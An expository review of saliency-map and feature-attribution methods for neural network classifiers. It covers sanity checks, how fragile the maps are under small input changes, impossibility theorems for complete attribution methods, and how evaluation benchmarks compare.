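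They conclude only that the experiment failed to show that Integrated Gradients is untrustworthy, not that it is trustworthy. That seems right for the scores but, as they acknowledge, it is less reassuring for the pictures, because those are what people look at.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplier and repeated the test on an Inception network. From the third stage of randomisation, the maps looked random, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half what it was with the multiplier. However, without the multiplier the method gives only the average gradient along the path, which measures sensitivity instead of contribution, and the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

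The multiplier does much less harm on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the Integrated Gradients scores changed immediately with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancelled, and the lists contain no outline for the multiplier to preserve.

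### One convolution is already an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no trained model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps. They explain the resemblance with a network that has one convolutional filter, a ReLU at every position, and an output that sums the results.

In this network, a pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In an area of even brightness, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradient changes.

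A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Take a filter with weights −2, 1 and 3, which multiply a pixel's left neighbour, the pixel itself and its right neighbour. In the row below, brightness falls from 5 to 1 halfway along, and the row continues unchanged on both sides:

| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 10 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
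| ReLU | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Gradient at the pixel | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The gradient is 2 everywhere except around the edge. Random, untrained weights often produce the same pattern.

Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the same thing happens in deeper networks. It can't fully explain the maps there, because the plain gradient map of Inception v3 did change when they randomised the weights. For Guided Backpropagation, they cite theoretical work by Weili Nie and colleagues showing that the method partly reconstructs its input under certain conditions. A partial copy of the photograph would show the bird's outline whether or not the network could recognise a bird.

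### Is the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains nothing but one digit. A trained network has to use the digit, and a random network can hardly respond to anything else, so the correct maps for the two networks may well be similar. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the centre. In such cases, a method could produce the same map for both networks because that map is correct for both.

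They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each digit came with a rectangle, a circle or no added shape. One network learned to classify the digit and another the shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In a third task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object each time, and its maps for untrained networks looked clearly different.

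These examples show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the network to some extent, but they don't make it more useful on the photographs where its maps barely changed. A developer looking for a fault in a bird classifier needs a method that responds to the fault on pictures of birds. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the redesigned test gives no reason to prefer either the plain gradient or Guided Backpropagation, since both pass it.

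Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. One is that the test rewards noise. A method does well if its maps before and after randomisation are dissimilar, and random speckle is dissimilar to everything. For two patches *A* and *B* in the same place on the two maps, one factor in SSIM is

(2σ*ᴀʙ* + *C*) / (σ*ᴀ*² + σ*ʙ*² + *C*)

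Here σ*ᴀʙ* is the covariance of the patches, σ*ᴀ*² and σ*ʙ*² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical patches. Unrelated patches have zero covariance, so with variances of 0.04 and a *C* of 0.001 the factor is about 0.01. A program that ignored the network and output new noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage unrelated to their accuracy.

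The other problem is that randomizing a network's upper layers leaves its lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can use the grass, so an accurate map should not highlight it before or after the randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a group of activations raises the input of a unit in the next layer, and an equally large group has activations at most a tenth as strong. Binder and colleagues proved that random weights give the weaker group the larger effect at most about 3 per cent of the time.

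The shortcuts in residual networks also carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The maps hardly changed, which was appropriate because the model's output was still similar.

This second objection applies only while some layers keep their trained weights. At the last of the 17 stages, no layer kept them, and Guided Backpropagation still drew the same bird. The objection about noise applies at every stage, but it concerns only methods that pass, so it can't be used to defend one that fails. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the network's weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

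In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the photograph before comparing it, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Averaging removes much of the speckle, and the gradient methods lost some of their lead. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

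Their efficient version uses the entropy of a histogram to measure how evenly a map's scores spread over the range of possible values, instead of comparing pairs of maps. It then calculates the relative rise in entropy after complete randomisation of the network. If the entropy goes from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. A larger rise counts as better because a random network should produce a less orderly map.

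Under the efficient version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. All ten methods changed to some degree, so all pass a yes-or-no test, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random scores. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original and the two new versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, and the new versions usually scored higher.

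*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) applies both of the original tests to methods that attach a margin of error to each score. The margins should widen as the network deteriorates.

Failing this kind of test is more informative than passing it. If a map looks the same for a fully random network as for a trained one, nobody should use it to find faults in the trained network on similar pictures, but a map that looks different may still be wrong.

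### Same network, shifted input

Maps can also change when the prediction stays the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when an engineer adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network to compensate. For example, the one-input model *f*(*x*) = 2*x* gives 2 at *x* = 1. If we add 1 to every input, the adjusted model is *g*(*x*) = 2*x* − 2, which gives 2 at the shifted input *x* = 2 and matches *f* on every other pair of corresponding inputs.

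Both models have a gradient of 2, but with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives *x* a score of 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 in the first and 2 × (2 − 0) = 4 in the second. Gradient times input gives the same two scores.

The same adjustment works in any network whose first layer computes weighted sums. If a unit computes *w*·*x* + *b* and every input grows by *m*, changing the bias to *b* − *w*·*m* cancels the shift, so later layers receive the same numbers as before.

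An obvious reply is that the baseline should shift too. The old baseline of 0 becomes 1 in the new units, which gives a score of 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, as before. The score of 4 satisfies completeness, since *g*(2) − *g*(0) = 2 − (−2) = 4, but it uses a different reference point, because an input of 0 to *g* corresponds to −1 in the old units.

Experiments by Kindermans and colleagues partly support this reply. They trained a network on MNIST with black as 0 and white as 1, then built an equivalent network for images in which black is −1 and white is 0. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the two networks different maps, because zero means black for one and white for the other. When the researchers instead set the baseline to the darkest value in the data, which is black for both networks, the maps were identical.

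Using the darkest value as the baseline doesn't always work. If the engineer adds a fixed checkerboard pattern to every image, a black image becomes a checkerboard, and no single-shade image corresponds to it. When Kindermans and colleagues tested this, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps from every baseline they tried. With another fixed pattern, the map for a digit showed a hand-drawn cat. Someone inspecting a picture would notice the cat, but the researchers worry that a similar distortion in a speech or text model could go unseen.

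Here too, adding the pattern to the baseline would restore the original scores, so the problem is the choice of baseline, not the mathematics of Integrated Gradients. But making that correction requires knowing how the data was transformed. A developer who has only *g* and its inputs cannot tell whether 0 or 1 stands for absence. The example is strong evidence against treating zero as a neutral default, but much weaker evidence against baseline methods in general.

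Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation did not change under the shift. Grad-CAM wouldn't either, because the feature maps and their gradients are the same in both networks. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

### Small changes to the photograph

A saliency map can change substantially even when the network stays the same and the photograph changes too little for a person to notice. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, labelled correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels. The labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

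Random changes barely altered the overall shape of the map, so a viewer who only wants to know roughly where the bright area is may not be misled. Carefully chosen changes of the same size altered the map far more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the bright area moved to a cloud above the truck, though the network still labelled the picture correctly. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

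Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are broken. A gradient map shows how sensitive the network is at one exact image, and it may be correct for both versions of the truck. In that case, the network's sensitivity differs that much between two nearly identical pictures. This defence works if the map is read only as a measure of sensitivity at one image. It doesn't help a doctor who takes the bright area as the reason for a diagnosis, since we would expect the reason to stay the same when the scan is slightly grainier.

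They explain the effect with second derivatives. If a photograph *x* changes by a small amount δ, its gradient changes by approximately *H*δ, where *H* is a table of how fast each gradient entry changes with each input value. In a linear model, *H* is zero, so the map never changes. In a curved model, tiny changes to a photograph's many input values can add up to a large change in the gradient.

### The curvature account

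In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog so that its map resembled the map of a cat, while the network's output stayed almost the same. They did this for six methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, with 100 images for each, and none of the altered images got a new label.

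Their explanation starts from the set of all images with the same class score. For a model with two inputs, this set is a curve, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along a straight curve doesn't change the gradient's direction, but where the curve bends sharply, a short move can change the direction a lot while the score stays the same.

The function max(*x*₁, *x*₂) has a contour with a corner. It equals 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), two points only 0.014 apart. The gradient is (1, 0) at the first point, where the output is sensitive only to *x*₁, and (0, 1) at the second, where it is sensitive only to *x*₂. Every ReLU can add such a corner, and a deep network has many ReLUs.

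Dombrowski and colleagues propose rounding off the corners. They compute the map on a copy of the network that uses a smooth function, softplus, in place of each ReLU:

softplus(*z*) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(β*z*))

For a large β, this is almost identical to a ReLU. As β gets smaller, the bend becomes gentler. Written with a ReLU, the maximum is *x*₂ + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), and smoothing it changes the gradients as follows:

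| | Gradient at (1.01, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

They prove a bound for the gradient method, assuming among other things that the gradient never gets too close to zero. Between two images with the same score, the direction of the gradient can change by at most β*C* times the distance between them along the contour, where *C* depends on the network's weights. Halving β halves the bound. The distance along a strongly curved contour can be much longer than the straight-line distance, which is another reason two images that look the same can have very different maps.

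In their experiments, lowering β restored the original maps of altered photographs, and a value around 1 worked well. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. For a one-layer network, they prove that softplus smoothing equals averaging the gradient over inputs with close to normally distributed noise. Softplus needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

Like SmoothGrad, this remedy produces a map of a different function from the network that made the prediction. In the toy function at (1.01, 1), for example, a tiny change in *x*₂ has no effect on the maximum, yet the smoothed map gives *x*₂ half the sensitivity.

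A developer can avoid the mismatch by building softplus into the network. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus and found that the scores then matched actual changes in the output more closely. The bound still allows the map to change, but more slowly, and Dombrowski and colleagues describe their smoothed maps only as more robust to manipulation.

### Same probabilities, different class scores

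Two networks can agree on the probability of every class for every possible image and still have unrelated gradient maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, trace this to softmax. If *fᵢ*(*x*) is the score of class *i*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = e^*fᵢ*(*x*) / Σ*ⱼ* e^*fⱼ*(*x*)

Adding the same function *q*(*x*) to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the softmax numerator and each term of the denominator by e^*q*(*x*), which cancels. But the gradient of the class score becomes ∇*fᵢ* + ∇*q*, and *q* can be any differentiable function.

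Suppose a model scores "tiger cat" as 2*x*₁ and "boxer" as *x*₂, and does not use the background pixel *x*₃. At (1, 1, 1) the scores are 2 and 1, and the probability of "tiger cat" is 0.73. Adding 5*x*₃ to both scores raises them to 7 and 6 but leaves the probability at 0.73. The gradient of the "tiger cat" score changes from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 5), so the background pixel now looks the most important. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same two maps as the gradient.

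The axiom of implementation invariance does not rule this out when the output to explain is the class score, because the two networks have different class scores and match only in their probabilities. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly control a part that all the scores share.

Grad-CAM has the same weakness. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) compares an ordinary VGG-19 network with an altered version that outputs the same probabilities. For photographs containing a soccer ball, Grad-CAM maps computed from the altered network's class scores were badly distorted and kept highlighting the upper left corner. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

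One option is therefore to explain the probability. With two classes, its gradient is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the difference between their scores, where the shared part cancels. In the example, this gives about (0.39, −0.20, 0) for both versions of the model. But when the network is almost certain, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero, so saturation returns. A probability map also mixes evidence for the cat with evidence against the dog.

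Directly explaining the difference between two class scores avoids the small factor. Finer-CAM does this only partly at its usual setting, because it subtracts 0.6 times the rival class's score. In the toy model, 0.4 of the added 5*x*₃ would remain.

In tests of accuracy, the best output to explain depends on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that Grad-CAM and its relatives tend to do better when they explain probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients tend to do better with class scores.

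The gradient of a class score can take any form, yet in ordinary networks it often traces the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the scores contain a second, unintended model. If *fᵢ*(*x*) is the score for class *i*, one can interpret exp(*fᵢ*(*x*)) as proportional to the probability of the image *x* among pictures of that class. Under this interpretation, the gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class, whether or not the change helps distinguish it from other classes.

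To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that brought the hidden model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured and explained the predictions better, and pushing the hidden model away from the real distribution had the opposite effect. The extra term also lowered one network's accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. They only conjecture that ordinary training produces the same alignment by accident. If they are right, a gradient map may trace the whole cat because that shape is typical of cat photographs, even in a network that tells tiger cats from boxers by stripes alone.

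## Do the scores tell how the model would behave if the image changed?

A developer who sees a bright patch on the cat usually wants to know how the model's output would change if that patch were different. An Integrated Gradients score doesn't show this, because it accounts for the whole change from the baseline to the photograph, and the model may behave quite differently on images close to the photograph.

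Take three models with a single input *x*, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Their outputs change in straight lines between the values shown:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Slope near the photograph | Integrated Gradients score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overshoots | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Rises late | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | +2 | 1 |

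Completeness forces all three scores to be 1, since *x* has to account for the entire rise from 0 to 1. But darkening *x* from 1 to 0.9 doesn't change the output of the model that levels off, raises the output of the one that overshoots, and lowers the output of the one that rises late.

A score of 0 can be just as misleading. If a model rises to 1 at *x* = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at *x* = 1, its score is 0, although its slope near the photograph is −2. A high score can also come entirely from changes in the output far from the photograph. If the model that levels off started at −4 instead of 0, its score would be 5 instead of 1, but it would behave the same between 0.5 and 1.

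When a model has more than one input, an input's score may not equal the effect of returning that input to its baseline, as it does when there is only one. For *x*₁ · *x*₂ at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores 1.5, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 3. A nonzero score, if computed exactly, still shows that the model responds to the input somewhere on the line between the baseline and the photograph.

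An input can get a score without carrying information about the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Integrated Gradients among the methods that give scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the right answer but help a model cancel noise. Suppose *x*₁ is an animal's brightness plus the brightness of the room's lighting, and *x*₂ is the lighting alone. The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers the animal's brightness. With a baseline of zero, the lighting gets a score of −*x*₂, even if it is unrelated to which animal is in the picture. The score correctly reflects the model's use of the lighting, but a doctor looking for signs of disease could easily misread such a score.

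### The impossibility theorem

The three models are a small example of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) treats reading the scores as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model's output stays constant when one feature changes by up to δ, and the alternative that the output varies significantly. A test takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

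The test's specificity is the probability that it accepts the null hypothesis when the model is constant. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the model varies. Both equal 1 for a perfect test. If someone ignores the scores and guesses at random, the two add up to 1. For example, rejecting at random 70 per cent of the time gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

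The theorem is that, for any complete and linear attribution method and any test that uses only its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so nobody can guarantee a better result than random guessing. Both Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. (SHAP is a popular method that applies Shapley's averaging over orders, with values from a set of baselines standing in for missing features.)

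One assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks easily satisfy. The other is that the behaviour in question is local, so a model can behave differently between the photograph's neighbourhood and the baselines.

The proof uses models that are sums of separate functions, *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ). Linearity makes the score of *x*ⱼ depend only on *f*ⱼ, and completeness then makes that score equal to *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) minus the average of *f*ⱼ over the baselines. Any behaviour of *f*ⱼ near the photograph is therefore compatible with any score, because *f*ⱼ can be changed further away to give the average that the score requires.

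A test that rejects with probability 0.7 when the score is 1 is right about the overshooting model 70 per cent of the time. But the model that levels off has the same score, so the test is right about it only 30 per cent of the time. Looking at the rest of the map doesn't help, because the other features can have the same functions and scores in both models.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof that a method can't always satisfy completeness if it must give zero to any feature that makes no difference near the input. Take a model that outputs 1 if *x*₁ is at least 0 and outputs 0 otherwise, whatever the value of *x*₂. If the baseline is at *x*₁ = −1 and the input is at *x*₁ = 1, small changes to the input don't affect the output, so both features must score zero, but completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1.

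### Why the plain gradient escapes

The plain gradient is not complete, but it distinguishes the three models, with values of 0, −2 and +2. By definition, it correctly describes how the output responds to small enough changes in the input.

How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model. The slopes in the table hold for any reduction in *x* of up to 0.5, but a ReLU network may have a kink much closer to the photograph. If the overshooting model also had a sharp dip between 0.98 and 0.99, its gradient at 1 would still be −2, but darkening the pixel by 0.015 would give a lower output than that gradient predicts.

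In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this limit precise. They start with every function a user considers possible and keep those that match the model's prediction at one input. The explanation then narrows this set further. They call it informative if, on some random samples of other inputs, the remaining functions can produce fewer combinations of predictions than the set could before the explanation. This is a weak requirement, because ruling out some behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood is enough.

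A gradient at one image doesn't tell how the model would behave on other images if the model could be any differentiable function, even one whose slope never exceeds a known limit. Given any finite sample of other images, one can alter the function in a neighbourhood of the original image too small to contain any of them, so that it has the required gradient at the original image and the same predictions on the sample. The same argument applies to any finite number of gradient explanations, so collecting more maps doesn't solve the problem.

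The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change. Suppose the slope at the photograph is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. Then raising *x* by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.18 and 0.22. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tables of data and leave images for later work, but softplus smoothing helps to meet the same requirement.

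### Is the worst case typical?

The theorem is about guarantees across a whole class of models, so a test could fail on one artificial model and still work on most of the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond artificial models.

One result is a proof that, for a simple family of models, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The proof leaves out the average of the baseline, so strictly it holds only for baselines that average zero. Errors this frequent can arise even in models that nobody designed to deceive. For example, a model might have two straight pieces of equal length, like those in the table, with slopes drawn independently from the same distribution, where positive and negative values are equally likely. The slopes have opposite signs half the time. In half of those cases, the piece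 further from the photograph is steeper and determines the sign of the score, so the sign is wrong in a quarter of all cases. With ten pieces and normally distributed slopes, it is wrong about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

Trained networks don't have random slopes, so the experiments matter more. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including a table of wine measurements and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and used 20 test examples. The recourse task, named after the advice a rejected loan applicant might want, was to predict from the attribution scores whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The spurious-feature task was to predict from the scores whether the output depends on the feature at all. The researchers checked these predictions by changing the feature and running the network.

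On images, every method they tested performed close to random guessing in both tasks. They compared sensitivity with specificity as well as measuring accuracy, because accuracy alone can mislead here. If 90 per cent of pixels make no difference, calling every pixel irrelevant is correct 90 per cent of the time, even without using the scores.

These results are a problem for anyone who interprets the scores of individual pixels, but they are weaker evidence about regions. For each image test, the researchers sampled ten pixels and changed them one at a time. A single pixel in a photograph rarely matters much, and the erratic gradients described earlier could easily hide the direction of its effect. A developer more often wants to know what the model would do if the stripes or the dog were removed. The experiments do not show whether the total score of a region would predict that any better.

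The theorem doesn't help here, however. If *x* in the three-model example is the brightness of the whole cat, and the background is black in both the photograph and the baseline, the scores of the cat's pixels must add up to 1 in all three models, even though dimming the cat slightly has a different effect in each.

### What extra assumptions buy

A limit on how fast the gradient changes can also make Integrated Gradients scores informative about the slope at the photograph, at least in principle. For one input that goes from 0 to 1, the score is the average slope over that range. If the slope can change by at most *L* per unit of distance, the slope at the photograph differs from that average by at most *L*/2. With a score of 1 and *L* = 1, the slope at the photograph must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the reader knows it is positive. No such limit holds for the three models in the table,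 because their slopes jump at *x* = 0.5.

For a real photograph, the margin is *L*/2 times the distance between the photograph and the baseline. An image with 150,528 colour values, all at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 194 units from a black baseline. With *L* = 1, the margin grows from 0.5 to 97, so the guarantee is useless unless the network is extremely smooth.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical models, recommends counterfactual baselines, which are altered versions of a patient's data that would get a different prediction. It assumes limits on the gradient and on how fast the gradient changes, and proves that a baseline nearer to the true counterfactual has a smaller upper bound on its error. Error here is the difference between the baseline's Integrated Gradients scores and those the true counterfactual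 would give. The result helps a developer who already trusts the true counterfactual's scores, though a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

Data scientists often average the absolute SHAP scores of a feature over many inputs and drop the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this can drop a feature the model depends on, even when the average is exactly zero. In their example, the data lie on a ring and the model clearly depends on both coordinates, yet one coordinate scores zero at every point of the ring. SHAP mixes coordinates from different points, so it also runs the model on points off the ring, where the model's outputs can hide the dependence.

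A feature is provably safe to drop if it scores zero for every combination of values that the features can take separately, even combinations that don't occur in the data. To include such combinations, an analyst can shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing the scores. The guarantee also extends to average scores that are small but not zero.

This works well enough for a table with a dozen columns. Shuffling the pixels in a collection of photographs the same way would produce coloured noise, so the result would describe how a cat classifier responds to noise rather than to photographs of cats.

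### Methods outside the theorem

The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, which is not complete. In a network that ends like ResNet, Grad-CAM can even support an exact prediction. Before the final ReLU and any rescaling, each cell of the map is proportional to how much the class score would drop if that cell's activations were set to zero.

But people usually change the photograph rather than the activations, and altering the pixels under one cell also alters many neighbouring cells, because the change passes through all the layers before the last. In networks with different final layers, even the prediction about activations can be wrong, as it was for the masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

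Other researchers have responded to the theorem by changing what the scores are for. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of a language model's internal components. Each training step picks a random number *k*, keeps the *k* highest-ranked components largely unchanged, and moves the others towards the values they would have for a different input. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original behaviour as well as possible. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

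Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem does not apply to their method. The first is that the method produces an ordering, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so the axioms do not constrain it. This reason is weak by itself, because ranking pixels by their Integrated Gradients scores also produces an ordering, and the theorem still limits what anyone can infer from it. The second, stronger reason is that the method directly optimises the task that the scores are meant to serve, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. But after one step of plain gradient descent, the learned scores are on average equal to a weighted form of Integrated Gradients, so any advantage over Integrated Gradients must come from the training that follows.

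*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than the theorem suggests, because scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions. For example, the product *x*₁ · *x*₂ equals 1 at (1, 1) and drops to 0 if either feature or both are set to zero. If the scores of the removed features are supposed to add up to the drop, each feature needs a score of 1, but then removing both should lower the output by 2. Giving the pair a single score of 1, counted once whether one or both features are removed, predicts all three drops correctly. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features, though someone still has to find the right groups.

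### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose making a change and running the model, which is a simpler way to learn how the model responds to it. Their theorem limits only tests that rely on attribution scores, so it doesn't apply to this method.

To check whether a feature matters within a distance δ, a program tries *n* values of it in that range and reports a dependence if the output changes. A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm, so specificity is 1. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit, and the developer cares about effects of size ε, then

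sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 2, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the term in brackets is 0.8, and 21 runs are enough for a sensitivity of 99 per cent. If the output can change ten times as fast, the same sensitivity requires 228 runs, because the effect may occur only in a narrower range, which random trials are more likely to miss. This guarantee therefore also depends on an assumption about the model, but more runs can make up for an output that changes faster than assumed, whereas extra computing time does not improve a test based on Integrated Gradients scores.

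The number of model runs needed rises quickly with the number of features. Trying 21 settings for each of a photograph's 150,528 colour values, one at a time, would take about 3.2 million runs, whereas Integrated Gradients scores them all with at most a few hundred gradient computations. Testing features in combination takes even more runs, since the number of combinations grows exponentially. Bilodeau and colleagues put the figure at about 20,000 queries for ten features.

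Most practical questions involve far fewer features than that. If a developer suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark, they only need to vary the watermark's opacity, and a few dozen runs will show whether the output changes with it. The hard part is suspecting the watermark. A saliency map that highlights the same corner of every photograph can quickly give the developer a reason to look there. Günther and colleagues still consider explanations useful as a heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm.

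## Which tests measure whether a map is right, and do they agree?

A saliency map gives a developer useful leads only if it is right often enough, which is hard to measure because there is no correct map to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we already knew which inputs a model relied on, we would not need to estimate them.

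When a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the model, the method or the test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* describes networks that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays fairly well, yet at most 3.3 per cent of their maps' top pixels lay in the area experts marked. The networks may have relied on something else in the X-rays, or the maps may have been wrong. The marked areas, which covered only 1.4 per cent of the image on average, may also have been too small for a fair test. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because of this ambiguity. But axioms can't show whether a particular map is right, so researchers have kept designing tests.

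### Does the heat fall on the object?

Localisation tests compare a map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues made the game harder by including objects that were not in the photograph. They computed a map for each of a classifier's top five predictions and let the method reject a prediction if the map's highest value fell below a threshold. Rejecting an absent object counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent, against 60.30 per cent for another method, c-MWP, which often highlighted arbitrary regions for absent objects.

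Localisation tests assume that the network uses the object. If a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them, a correct map would highlight the snow and count as a miss, while a wrong map that highlighted the dog would count as a hit. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also objects that these tests penalise faithful maps when a model uses the surroundings.

*Scaling Vision Models* used localisation to check whether larger networks have better maps. It covers 11 networks with 7 to 303 million parameters, five attribution methods, and three image collections: pets, collapsed lungs and COVID-19 X-rays. One of its measures, rank accuracy, selects as many top-scoring pixels as the outlined region contains and gives the share that fall inside it. The largest network did significantly best in only 11 of 90 comparisons within families of networks. A smaller network matched or beat it in 31, and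 the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were small or negligible.

The scores were also low. On the pets, a random ranking would score about 0.30 on average, because that is the share of the image inside the outline. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on the network, and Grad-CAM between 0.31 and 0.46.

The other measure averages the share of positive attribution that lies inside the outline and the share of negative attribution that lies outside it. Integrated Gradients scored almost exactly 0.5 on every network and collection, as expected if positive and negative scores are spread over the object and the background in the same way. The sign of a score therefore gave almost no clue to where the object was. Grad-CAM can't score above 0.5 because its final ReLU removes all negative values. So although it beat Integrated Gradients on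 the pets in rank accuracy (0.458 to 0.358) for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, it lost on the signed measure (0.225 to 0.500).

### Removing and adding pixels

Deletion and insertion tests need no outline. A deletion test replaces the photograph's pixels in steps, highest-scoring first, and measures the area under the curve of the class score. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and adds the photograph's pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. For the husky classifier, both tests should favour a map that highlights the snow.

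Tests that erase part of a photograph are hard to interpret because the result is unlike the images the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but networks trained on such images still reached 63.53 per cent. The altered photographs therefore kept most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the fall occurred because the ordinary network had not been trained on images altered in this way.

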